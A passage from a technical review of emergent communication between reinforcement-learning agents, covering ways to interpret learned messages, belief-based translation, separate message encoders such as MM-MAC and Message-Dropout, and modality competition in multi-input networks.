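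Switching off the channel after training to see whether the reward falls can also mislead. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so an agent that has never received a row of zeros may behave badly when it does, even if its partner's messages carried no information. The formal definition of positive listening has the same problem because it compares a message with zeros. It is safer to replace one familiar message with another, or to train a second set of agents without a channel from the start.

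### Success without naming the objects

Even if the receiver uses the messages in the referential game with two photographs, a symbol sent for a beaver may not mean "beaver". Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested whether symbols have such meanings, using photographs from 463 categories and 100 possible symbols. An existing image-recognition network first turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, which the agents received instead of raw pixels. Such networks capture a good deal about what a picture shows.

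The game had two versions. In one, the sender and receiver saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so the sender might have to signal "beaver" about an animal the receiver could not see. This version was meant to force the agents to communicate about categories.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave trained agents pairs of random number lists instead of the image data. The table shows how often the receiver picked the right item. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

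| Training game | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise depicts no objects, so the symbols that worked for it cannot have named any. The way the agents represented the photographs makes it unlikely that they used object names for photographs and something else for noise, though this is possible in principle.

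Bouchacourt and Baroni compared representations by calculating how similar each pair of images was inside one agent, then correlating these similarities with those inside the other agent or in the original image data. In the successful runs with the same photographs, sender and receiver correlated at 0.98 with each other but only at 0.33 with the image data. In the few runs that failed, the agents correlated less with each other (0.39) and stayed closer to the data. Success was thus associated with representations that the agents shared but that departed from the image data. For example, two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the data but −0.27 inside the sender. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

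The game with different photographs reduced these oddities but did not remove them. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and in those the agents correlated at 0.90 with each other and at about 0.4 with the data. The two agents never saw the same picture, so their 83% success rate means that the messages conveyed something typical of the category. That may have been a colour or texture common to pictures of beavers rather than the idea of a beaver.

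Bouchacourt and Baroni suspect that the sender compares the two items and reports a difference between them, as a person might say "the darker one". When they switched which of two noise lists was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This fits their view, but a sender with a fixed name for each list would also change its symbol whenever the two names differed. A better test would keep the target and change the other item, because the symbol should then change only if the sender is comparing the two.

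*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) offers a related explanation. Agents can do well by computing something like a hash code, a short label derived from low-level image content, possibly even from pixels. When the sender sees only the target and the receiver must find it among 128 images, the message must carry more information, but a hash can still provide it. The messages are then reliably linked to input that both agents receive, but a person who labels the symbols by looking at the photographs will still label them wrongly.

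### Reading messages in a 3D building

Messages are easier to interpret when an experimenter can guess what the agents need to tell each other and test the guess. Patel, Wani and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*, studied two agents searching scanned indoor scenes for coloured cylinders. The navigator had a first-person view of the scene and knew the colour of the next cylinder to find. The oracle could not move, but had a map showing the cylinders and the navigator's position and heading. At each step, the two exchanged messages twice before the navigator moved.

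Communication clearly helped navigators find three cylinders in order. A navigator on its own found 26% of the cylinders, and pairs whose messages were random found 24% to 28%. Pairs that sent two real numbers found 63%. Pairs whose messages were weights on two learned "words" found 70%, as did a single agent that had the map.

Patel and colleagues expected the navigator's first message to give the colour it was looking for. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that can only add up weighted inputs, to predict the colour from the two numbers in the message. It picked the right colour out of eight 69.7% of the time. They expected the oracle's second message to give the cylinder's direction. A probe predicted which of four ranges of angle the direction fell in, with left and right treated alike, and was right 58% of the time, against 25% by chance.

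For two-word messages, Patel and colleagues sorted the weights into three classes. One class of oracle message corresponded to cylinders behind the navigator or out of sight, another to cylinders close in front, and the third to cylinders farther ahead. A classifier could predict the class from the cylinder's position with about 89% accuracy.

For the navigator's messages, the corresponding figure was almost 100%, but this shows only that the navigator was consistent, because the classifier predicted the message from the colour. The navigator sent one class of message for red, white and black and another for the rest, so a receiver that knew the class would still have at least three possible colours to choose from. A probe would have to predict the situation from the message to show what a receiver could learn from it.

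Patel and colleagues also report that the navigator moved forward 63.4% of the time after the "farther ahead" message and 43.9% of the time after "behind", and they treat this as evidence of listening. As with the coin, though, the navigator may have moved forward because it could see a distant cylinder ahead. Their interventions support this explanation. Performance stayed the same when the oracle sent random messages while the cylinder was in view, but the share of cylinders found fell to 29% when they put a wrong cylinder in the scene and left the map unchanged. The navigator relied on its own view when it had one, so its large gain over the pairs with random messages must come from the part of the search when the cylinder was out of view. An average over whole episodes would have hidden this difference.

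### Translation by belief

To use a probe, researchers must first guess what a message contains. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed a more general method that translates "neuralese", their name for the vectors that networks learn to exchange, into human phrases. Ordinary machine translation learns from sentences paired with their translations, but no such pairs exist here because nobody speaks both languages. Their method instead treats two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same belief about the sender's situation.

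Let s be what the sender observes and o what the receiver observes. On receiving m, an ideal receiver would hold the belief given by Bayes' rule:

β(m, o) = p(s | m, o) = p(m | s) p(s, o) ÷ Σₛ′ p(m | s′) p(s′, o).

The term p(m | s) is the sender's code, and p(s, o) gives how often the two observations occur together. To compare a message m with a possible translation m′, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical beliefs and grows as they differ:

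D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σₛ β(s) log [β(s) ÷ β′(s)].

The quality of a translation is the average of this quantity over the situations in which the messages would occur:

q(m, m′) = E[D_KL(β(m, o) ‖ β(m′, o)) | m, m′].

The best translation of m is the phrase with the lowest q. In practice the sums are too large to compute, so the method estimates them from sampled situations.

Suppose a road is blocked half the time. A learned agent sends the message m 90% of the time when the road is blocked and 10% of the time when it is clear. People say "stop" 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. A listener should therefore believe that the road is blocked with probability 0.9 after receiving m and 0.8 after hearing "stop". The divergence between these beliefs is 0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.037. Because it is small, "stop" is a good translation of m, even though people and agents use the two messages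 at different rates in each situation.

Meaning could also be defined by what the receiver does. Andreas and colleagues show that this can change the translation. In their example, the three shapes are a large one with few sides, a small one with many sides, and a large hexagon. The receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides.

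A translation meant to preserve belief turns "hexagon" into "many". The receiver then gives the hexagon a probability of ½, whereas the original word would have given it 1 and "few" would have ruled it out. But after "many" the receiver can't tell which lever to pull, while after "few" it pulls "large", which is correct. A translation meant only to produce the right action should therefore use "few", even though it is false. Andreas and colleagues prefer to preserve belief because they want people to understand what a system is doing as well as cooperate with it.

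### How much reward can translation lose?

Accurate beliefs also put a limit on the damage to the task. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the translation has q no greater than D, then

E[reward with translation] ≥ E[reward with a common language] − √(2D).

The proof uses the largest difference, δ, between the probabilities that the two beliefs give to the same event. An action's expected reward differs by at most δ between the two beliefs. The action that a receiver would choose on hearing the original message therefore looks at most δ worse under the translated belief. A receiver of the translation chooses the action that looks best under the translated belief, so its choice looks at least as good. Judged by the original belief, this choice is at most δ worse than it looked, so the total loss is at most 2δ. By Pinsker's inequality, δ ≤ √(D/2), where D is the divergence between the beliefs,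 so the loss is at most √(2D).

With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. With D = 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it gives no guarantee. For "stop" in the road example, the bound is about 0.27. For "hexagon" and "many", D is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the bound gives no guarantee in exactly the case where belief and action conflict.

The result assumes a game with one message and one action, and a reward that depends only on the action and the two observations. It also assumes that the receiver forms its belief by Bayes' rule and then picks the best action, though trained networks may do neither. The proof also depends on a condition it doesn't state, because it averages over the receiver's observations in one way to measure D and in another to add up the reward. The two averages agree if the receiver's observation is unrelated to what the sender sees, but in many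 tasks it isn't.

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on games about colours, photographs of birds, and driving. In the driving game, two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without a collision. Pairs of people played 382 games and could send messages of one to three words. In the main test, a listener had to guess from a translated message which of two situations the sender had been in. A simple model trained on the human games stood in for human listeners and agreed with real people in 77% to 83% of cases. They compared the method with a "most likely phrase" method, which picked the phrase that people used most in the situations where the agent sent its message.

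| Driving game, share of correct guesses | Random phrase | Most likely phrase | Closest belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human message, learned agent guesses | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Agent message, model of a human guesses | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Matching beliefs did best, but its score of 0.57 was not far above guessing. Without translation, learned agents scored 0.85 with each other's messages and the model of a human scored 0.77 with human messages, so translation lost most of the content. When a learned agent drove with a replayed human partner, belief-based translation earned a reward of 1.54, against 1.49 for the most likely phrase and 1.35 for a random one. The agents completed about two thirds of the games with either of the first two methods. Belief-based translation worked better on colours and birds. For colours, the listener did slightly better with translated agent messages than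 with human ones, perhaps because the agents described colours better than the people in the data.

### Interpretation since 2025

Belief-based translation requires records of people playing the same game. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tried to translate without such records. They trained a translation system on messages from referential games with photographs and on a separate set of English image captions. The training data did not pair messages with captions, so the system had to align the two languages by their overall patterns.

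Levy and colleagues scored the translations with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with reference captions on a scale from 0 to 100. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2, depending on how similar the other pictures in the game were to the target, and the baseline scored 0.07. The translations usually got the main object or theme right but missed details. Translation quality did not correlate across training runs, even on the same test pictures, which suggests that each run produced its own code.

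A readable caption is still weak evidence about meaning, because a system trained on captions will produce them whatever the messages encode. If a sender reacts to large areas of yellow and green, and most such pictures show giraffes, "a giraffe in a field" will often describe the picture correctly even though the message encodes only color. Like the agents that succeeded on noise, Levy and colleagues' agents started from an image-recognition network. A similar test with noise would help show whether their messages encode objects or only visual features such as color.

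Other recent work looks for the units of a code. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) defines the task as finding the smallest pairs of form and meaning in a collection of messages whose full meanings are already known. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes an algorithm of this kind. It groups messages by a property of the image, such as the shape on the left, and looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that never vary in any group.

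In games with simple drawings of two shapes, the messages reflected which shapes were present and whether they were filled, but no position in the message carried information about how the shapes were placed. Agents in these games picked the right picture only 24% to 36% of the time. With real photographs, they succeeded in about 95% of cases, yet their messages had almost no topographic similarity, a measure of whether similar inputs get similar messages. The rules relating these messages to the photographs tended to link a whole combination of symbols to one property, such as skateboarding. Success at the game evidently did not depend on having a code that people can take apart.

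Both approaches rely on messages and known properties of the input, so they describe the sender's code but can't show whether the receiver uses the same distinctions. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies never check whether agents that coordinate well also interpret their signals alike. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) suggest intervening on trained networks to learn how agents derive meaning from messages, and comparing the agents' internal representations to identify similar messages. They present this as a research direction and report no experiments. They also warn that such methods can produce convincing but false explanations, and that researchers have no ground truth to check them against.

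## Does a separate input channel for messages improve interpretation?

Probes, interventions and translation examine agents after training. Another approach is to design the receiver to interpret messages better. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Communication with Multi-Modal Information Fusion*, argue that researchers have concentrated on what agents send, when and to whom, and neglected how well agents understand what they receive. They propose that the receiver should process messages and observations in separate parts of its network before combining them, since the two come from different sources.

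### Ways to combine messages and observations

Most receivers treat a message as one more observation. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) sorts methods by whether the message goes into the policy, into the network that estimates future reward, or into both. The simplest design is concatenation, which joins the observation and the message into one list of numbers. In *A perspective on multi-agent communication for information fusion* (2019), for example, one agent senses only the colours of landmarks and the other only their shapes. Each agent's input is a single vector containing its distances to the landmarks, the property it can sense and the symbols it has received.

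Even concatenation gives the message some weights of its own. Let o be the observation, m the message and W the weights of the network's first layer. W consists of a part Wₒ that multiplies o and a part Wₘ that multiplies m, so

W[o; m] = Wₒo + Wₘm.

Applying one linear layer to a concatenated message and observation is equivalent to applying a separate linear layer to each and adding the outputs. The sender in *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) uses separate layers in this way to combine a sound with a message from its partner. A message has a separate channel in a stronger sense only if it passes through its own nonlinear layers before it is combined with the observation. Engineers who work with several sensors call this late fusion. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) explains that early fusion processes the raw inputs together,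 while late fusion extracts features from each input and then adds or concatenates them.

A receiver with several partners also has to combine their messages with each other. Attention does this by giving each message a weight that depends on the receiver's situation. The network computes a query vector q from the receiver's own information, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each message j. The result is the weighted sum Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with

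wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₗ exp(q·kₗ ÷ √d),

where d is the length of the keys. If two messages have scores (q·k ÷ √d) of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The weights always add up to 1, so a receiver with a single partner gives that partner's message a weight of 1 whatever it contains. Discarding a message altogether requires an additional gate, such as the threshold in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which masks messages that the network rates as unimportant.

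Attention does not always do better than simpler methods. Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023), in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, compared attention with averaging all incoming messages. In each round, every agent randomly received one of two labels from a larger pool and had to say how many other agents had the same label. Each message contained 16 numbers. The table gives the average reward per agent over five runs, where 1 is a perfect score.

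| Agents | Labels in the pool | No communication | Averaging | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.380 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.379 | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.379 | 0.993 | 0.847 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Averaging did at least as well as attention in every setting. Averaging suits the task because every message matters equally and the agents only have to count. There were no irrelevant messages for attention to filter out, and it added three more layers to train.

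Other comparisons have favored different methods. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), attention over the internal representations of three agents led to faster learning and higher final performance than concatenation. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best receiver passed each message through a small network and summed the outputs. It outperformed receivers that concatenated the messages in a fixed order or averaged them before any processing. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 29 publications and concluded that no communication method is best for every problem.

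### Message-Dropout

Separate encoders for messages were in use before anyone claimed that they help agents understand messages. *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) used them for receivers that had too much input. In one of its tasks, agents on a grid must surround and capture evaders. Each agent observes an area of 7 × 7 cells in three layers, which show other pursuers, evaders and walls, and sends a copy of this 147-number observation as its message. An agent with five partners therefore receives 735 numbers from them, and its own observation is only a sixth of its input, although it is usually the most important part.

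Kim and colleagues divided the network that estimates future reward into three parts:

Q(o, m, a) = h(f(o, a), g(m)).

The function f extracts features from the agent's own observation, g extracts features from the messages, and h combines them. During training, each partner's whole message was set to zero with probability p, independently of the other messages. The agent's own observation was never dropped. After training, the agent uses every message but multiplies the outgoing weights of the message inputs by 1 − p. With p = 0.2, for example, a message was present in 80% of the training samples, so multiplying by 0.8 keeps its average contribution the same.

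An agent with five partners can face 2⁵ = 32 combinations of present and missing messages. Training a single network on all of them, including the case where every message is missing, teaches the agent to act on its own observation and use whatever messages arrive.

Dropout rates of about 0.2 to 0.3 worked best in the pursuit game. With eight pursuers and no dropout, agents that received all messages caught fewer evaders than agents that received none, because the large input made learning too hard. Dropping single numbers instead of whole messages helped less, and dropping the agent's own observation along with the messages slowed training.

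Dropout also made the agents more robust to losing some links. When Kim and colleagues broke half of the links after training, agents trained with dropout outperformed those trained with all messages and those trained with none. When they broke every link, the agents trained without messages did best. A likely reason is that agents trained with dropout rarely encounter complete silence. With five partners and p = 0.2, all messages are missing in only 0.2⁵ of the training samples, or about 1 in 3,000.

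The evidence for the separate encoders themselves is that learning failed when Kim and colleagues instead concatenated observations and messages at the input, both in the pursuit game with eight agents and in another game called Waterworld. In Waterworld, however, the additional inputs went to a critic, a network that evaluates actions during training, so only the pursuit game tested receivers of messages. The separate design also gave the agent's own observation more layers than the messages, which may have helped as much as the separation did.

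None of these agents had to learn a code, because every message was a raw observation in the same format as the receiver's own. The experiments show that separate encoders can make a large input manageable, but they did not test whether separate encoders help agents interpret messages.

### MM-MAC: messages as a second modality

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim. They compare an agent that observes its surroundings and receives messages to a person who sees and hears, and treat the two inputs as different modalities, a term for kinds of input such as images, sound and text. Their method, Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Communication (MM-MAC), adapts an existing model for learning from several modalities. It works as follows:

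1. Encoders turn the observation o and the received messages c into three groups of latent variables, which are numbers that the network computes for its own use. Zₒ is for what is specific to the observation, Z꜀ for what is specific to the messages, and Zᵣ for what helps to predict the reward r.
2. Further networks turn these into three factors, Fₒ, F꜀ and Fᵣ.
3. Decoders reconstruct the observation from Fₒ and Fᵣ, and the messages from F꜀ and Fᵣ. They predict the reward from Fᵣ alone.
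4. Training reduces the squared errors of all three:

   L = E[‖o − ô‖² + ‖c − ĉ‖² + (r − r̂)²],

   where ô, ĉ and r̂ are the reconstructions and the prediction.
5. The policy receives a joint representation of both inputs and computes the next action and the next message from it.

The reconstruction terms penalize the encoders for discarding the content of a message, because the decoder then cannot rebuild it and the loss rises. Predicting the reward encourages the network to collect whatever is relevant to the task in one place.

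Wang and colleagues added this module to four existing methods. TarMAC uses attention so that messages can reach the agents that need them. SchedNet decides which agents may send when bandwidth is limited. The causal influence method rewards agents for messages that change what others do, and IMAC limits how much information messages carry. The ordinary policy network that Wang and colleagues show for comparison encodes the observation and then concatenates the result with the raw messages. Compared with that network, MM-MAC adds an encoder for messages, reconstruction of both inputs, prediction of the reward and more weights to train. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that adds these one at a time, so we can't tell from their results how much of any gain comes from separating the inputs.

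The first test was Traffic Junction, in which cars must cross one or more junctions without colliding. Each car had a vision range of zero, so it relied on messages to learn about the others. The easy level had up to 5 cars, the medium level 10 and the hard level 20. The table shows success rates in per cent without and with the module, and the gain.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
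| TarMAC | 91.7 ± 3.1 → 93.1 ± 3.7 (+1.4) | 86.3 ± 3.6 → 88.0 ± 4.1 (+1.7) | 74.7 ± 4.7 → 75.6 ± 5.2 (+0.9) |
| SchedNet | 90.6 ± 4.7 → 91.2 ± 4.6 (+0.6) | 87.3 ± 5.2 → 88.6 ± 5.3 (+1.3) | 73.7 ± 5.7 → 77.9 ± 5.4 (+4.2) |
| Causal influence | 92.7 ± 4.2 → 93.4 ± 3.7 (+0.7) | 91.0 ± 4.7 → 92.1 ± 4.4 (+1.1) | 78.0 ± 7.6 → 79.6 ± 5.1 (+1.6) |
| IMAC | 93.1 ± 3.4 → 94.2 ± 3.9 (+1.1) | 92.3 ± 3.7 → 92.7 ± 4.1 (+0.4) | 81.7 ± 4.4 → 85.6 ± 5.1 (+3.9) |

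All twelve gains are positive, ranging from 0.4 to 4.2 points and averaging 1.6, but each is smaller than either of the ± values printed beside it. Wang and colleagues state that they averaged their results over five training runs and that error bars show standard errors, but they don't say whether the ± values in this table are standard errors or standard deviations. No single gain is convincing in either case. If the ± values are standard errors, the gain of 4.2 points for SchedNet is only about half the standard error of the difference, √(5.7² + 5.4²) ≈ 7.9. If they are standard deviations, the clearest gain, for IMAC on the hard level, is about 1.3 standard errors.

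The gains in all twelve comparisons are stronger evidence. If the module had no effect and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the probability of this result would be 1 in 4,096. A small real improvement is therefore plausible, though a larger network or more careful tuning could also produce one.

The remaining results are learning curves. Wang and colleagues report that the methods learned faster and earned more reward with the module in four battles from the video game StarCraft II, three between equal forces and one with five marines against six. They also tried the causal influence method in two social dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents earn their own rewards from a limited supply of apples and can gain in the short run at the group's expense. Collective reward was higher with the module.

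Two further tests used a grid world called MarlGrid. In FindGoal, three agents had to reach a target and earned a bonus if all three arrived in time. In RedBlueDoors, two agents earned a reward only if the red door opened before the blue one. The baseline agents in these tests already learned their messages by reconstructing observations, but agents with the fusion module completed episodes faster.

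Wang and colleagues also examined the networks of one agent in the StarCraft battle with three marines on each side. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs, with 1 as the closest match. Judging by the scale of the published diagram, the similarity between the policy's layers ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 without the module and from roughly 0.65 to 0.95 with it. They conclude that the fused features are more informative and easier to turn into actions.

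The higher similarity suggests that later layers need to do less processing, but it is weak evidence about the messages, because a network that ignored them could also have similar layers. CKA also cannot distinguish one code from another, because relabelling the messages consistently in sender and receiver leaves every later layer unchanged.

Every performance test measured an agent's reward with the partners it had trained with. None replaced one message with another to see whether the receiver's action changed, or used a probe to find out how the receiver interpreted a message. None paired agents from separate runs or altered the sender's code after training. The gains could therefore come from the receiver making better use of its own observation.

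### Why a separate encoder doesn't select a code

There is also a general reason to doubt that separation can settle what messages mean. Suppose there are N symbols, and each reaches the encoder as a list of N numbers with a 1 in the symbol's position and 0 everywhere else. When the first layer multiplies this list by its weight matrix W, it simply picks out one column of W. If the sender swaps A and B, a receiver whose columns for A and B are also swapped computes exactly the same features as before. For any permutation of the symbols, written as a matrix P,

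(WPᵀ)(Pm) = Wm.

If a permutation P relabels the messages, changing a separate encoder's first-layer weights from W to WPᵀ cancels the relabelling, so the later layers and the receiver's actions stay the same. Random initialisation is as likely to produce WPᵀ as W, so training does not favour one labelling over another. The same is true when messages are concatenated with the receiver's other inputs, because the messages still have their own columns of weights.

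The additional losses in MM-MAC don't change this. A decoder can permute its output in the same way as the sender permutes its messages, and the error stays the same:

‖Pc − Pĉ‖² = ‖c − ĉ‖².

The relabelled pair takes the same actions and earns the same reward, so the error in predicting the reward is also the same. MM-MAC's messages are vectors of real numbers, so P can also be any rotation.

Reconstruction preserves the symbol but not what it refers to. In the two-door game, a receiver that opens the wrong door every time could still reconstruct A and B without error. The robot that receives K from a partner with a thermal camera could also reconstruct K, even though it cannot sense heat.

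*M2I2* (2025) instead trains the receiver to reconstruct the global state of the environment from the messages, so the receiver has to link them to things beyond its own view. This comes closer to interpretation, but the link still holds only for the codes used in training. If the sender and receiver relabel their messages in the same way, the receiver can reconstruct the state just as well.

A receiver's architecture can make some types of code more likely. For example, in experiments by Vanneste and colleagues with eight labels and messages of four numbers, the agents that averaged their messages used only two of the numbers. The points for the eight labels lay along a curve. As one number grew roughly exponentially, the other grew roughly logarithmically.

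A curve of this shape solves a problem that averaging creates. If the labels were evenly spaced on a straight line, receiving labels 1 and 3 would give the same average as receiving label 2 twice. On a rising curve that gradually flattens out, no two pairs of points have the same midpoint, so the receiver can work out which labels its partners have. The learned code came close to this, with only one pair of averages that were hard to tell apart. But the eight labels can be assigned to the eight points in 8! = 40,320 equally good ways, so the position of each label on the curve depends on the training run.

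Agents built on language models face a similar limit when they exchange internal vectors instead of text. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, two copies of the same model can use each other's vectors without further training. Different models need a learned alignment, such as a network that converts one model's vectors into the other's. A separate input channel for the vectors does not provide this alignment.

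### What separate processing can still improve

Wang and colleagues could reply that agents still have to learn the code they settle on, and that a better receiver makes this easier. The failure of concatenation in the pursuit game supports them. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) does too. Some of its training runs failed when sender and receiver both started untrained, but reached the level of engineered communication when the sender was paired with a competent receiver. Those runs had therefore failed for lack of a capable receiver. However, a competent receiver already has a code for the sender to learn, which an untrained receiver with a separate encoder lacks.

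Separate processing doesn't always make learning easier. In *Effective Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Modality Alignment and Importance Enhancement*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to reach a target on a grid. The agent could find the target using either a picture of the grid or the direction of a sound, but it learned more slowly from both together than from the picture alone. The researchers sped up learning by adding one loss that makes the features of the two inputs similar at each moment and another that keeps features from different moments distinct. The second loss keeps a useful input from becoming uninformative when its features are matched to those of a useless one.

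Making a message's features resemble those of the observation suits cases where both describe the same state. But a message is often most useful when it describes something the receiver can't observe, and matching the features could then remove the information the receiver needs.

Separate features also let a receiver give a message more or less weight. Ma and colleagues showed that this helps in a second task with two possible targets. A sound indicated the correct target, but only while the agent stood on a certain line, and everywhere else the sound was noise. Agents with fixed weights for sight and sound failed to learn a good policy, while an agent that changed the weights from moment to moment did much better.

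A receiver that gives a message too much weight can do worse than one that ignores it. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the current temperature. Without a message, it chose the correct weather tool. When its partner told it that the tool had already run and that the next step was to read the result, the agent followed this advice and chose the wrong target. A separate channel would have helped only if the agent had also learned when to trust its own view over its partner's.

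Finally, separate features let the receiver compare a message with an observation. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), agents exchange long vectors and combine them according to similarity scores. The receiver's perception branch gives more weight to dissimilar messages, and its action-selection branch gives more weight to similar ones. Such a comparison requires messages and observations to have a common format. If the two encoders have learned unrelated features, a low similarity score may reflect only that mismatch, rather than a disagreement between the message and the observation.

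### Why a network may neglect one of its inputs

A separate channel does not guarantee that the receiver uses it. Networks that learn from several inputs at once often rely on one and neglect the others. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that this happens in a simplified model of late fusion, where the network adds the outputs of two encoders. In this model, each input contains enough information to classify all but a small share of examples correctly. A network trained on one input learns its features well, but when the two encoders are trained together, the network learns only some of the inputs properly and can perform worse than one trained on a single input.

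The cause is a race between the encoders. Let x measure how well an encoder's weights match a useful feature in its input. In the model, the encoder's output near zero grows as a power of x, with an exponent q of at least 3. With q = 3, learning follows approximately

dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀ ÷ (1 − kx₀t),

where x₀ is the match at the start and k is a constant. An encoder that starts at 0.02 takes off at around t = 50/k. By then, an encoder that started at 0.01 has only reached 0.02. Once the faster encoder classifies nearly all training examples correctly, the error that drives learning almost disappears, and the slower encoder stays where it is.

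In the proof by Huang and colleagues, random starting weights decide the winner. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose more generally that a network relies on whichever input it can learn from fastest. To measure this reliance, they gave a network one branch for each input, with connections between the branches. They then cut off one input's influence on the other branch by replacing its features with their average over the training data. The utilisation rate of input 1 is

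u(1 | 0) = (A − A′) ÷ A,

where A is the accuracy of the branch for input 0 with information from input 1, and A′ is its accuracy without it. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth images, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour. In other words, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour. Adjusting training so that the network learned from both inputs at similar speeds improved its accuracy on new examples in three datasets.

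The start of training seems to matter most. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that disrupting early training can make networks lose the ability to combine inputs, even when the inputs are equally informative, as with two camera views. In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), joint training on colour and depth images suppressed one of the two inputs, although it worked well alone, and disturbing early learning did irreversible damage. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) compares 25 combinations of earlier training for a sound encoder and an image encoder. The information available only from both inputs together peaked after a moderate amount of separate training.

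Messages are at a particular disadvantage to observations early in training. An observation is informative from the first training step, while messages are noise until the sender learns a code. By the time messages become useful, the receiver may already rely on its observation, and a sender whose messages are ignored gets little training signal to improve them. The risk that the receiver ignores messages should be greatest when the observation is nearly sufficient. In Traffic Junction without vision, by contrast, the observation leaves out the other cars, so the receiver can't do well without messages.

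Message-Dropout and MM-MAC affect this risk differently. Dropping messages makes the receiver rely more on its own observation, which helps when too many messages overwhelm it but could make neglect worse when the observation already dominates. Reconstruction in MM-MAC keeps the content of messages in the receiver's features, but the policy can still give those features little weight. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the policy used them. Experimenters could measure this with the method of Wu and colleagues, by replacing the message features with their average and recording the change in reward.

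Recent experiments with messages give only indirect evidence that agents neglect them. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* reports that runs with a learned channel fell into the same two clusters as runs with no channel, one successful and one unsuccessful, but a few more of the learned-channel runs were in the successful cluster. The silent agents learned to stand still and scored 0, while a simple scripted strategy with no channel succeeded in 24% of episodes, so comparing only with the silent agents would have overstated the value of communication.

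In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), agents control different joints of a simulated robot. They practised with messages in a learned model of the environment, and in some runs they had to act without messages. When four agents controlled a four-legged robot called Ant, reward did not fall. When two agents controlled Ant, reward fell by 19%, which was within the variation between runs. For a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, reward fell from 2,527 to 982. Agents that do equally well without messages may have ignored useful ones, or the task may not have required any. Training other agents without messages from the start would help to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

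## How far does the comparison with human senses hold?

The case for a separate message encoder rests partly on Wang and colleagues' comparison of agents with people, which likens observing to seeing and receiving a message to hearing. Their diagram of fusion pairs slightly different inputs, vision and language, and gives "turn left", "turn right" and "slow down" as examples of language. Language is not a sense, because a person can hear an instruction, read it or watch someone sign it, but must know the language to follow it.

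Research on human perception describes precisely how people combine information from two senses. It also specifies what the two inputs must have in common, so we can use it to test the comparison.

### How people combine two senses

Ernst and Bülthoff, in *Merging the senses into a robust percept* (2004), distinguish sensory integration from sensory combination. Integration merges redundant signals, which estimate the same property in the same units and coordinates. Combination covers signals that are not redundant, such as those that complement each other. For example, someone holding an object usually sees its front while their fingers explore its back, so sight and touch each provide information the other lacks.

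Integration has a simple mathematical form. Let each sense i give an estimate ŝᵢ whose errors have variance σᵢ². If the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the most precise unbiased estimate is the weighted average

ŝ = Σᵢ wᵢŝᵢ, with wᵢ = (1 ÷ σᵢ²) ÷ Σⱼ (1 ÷ σⱼ²).

The reliability of an estimate is 1 ÷ σ². When two estimates are combined, their reliabilities add, so the combined estimate is more precise than either alone.

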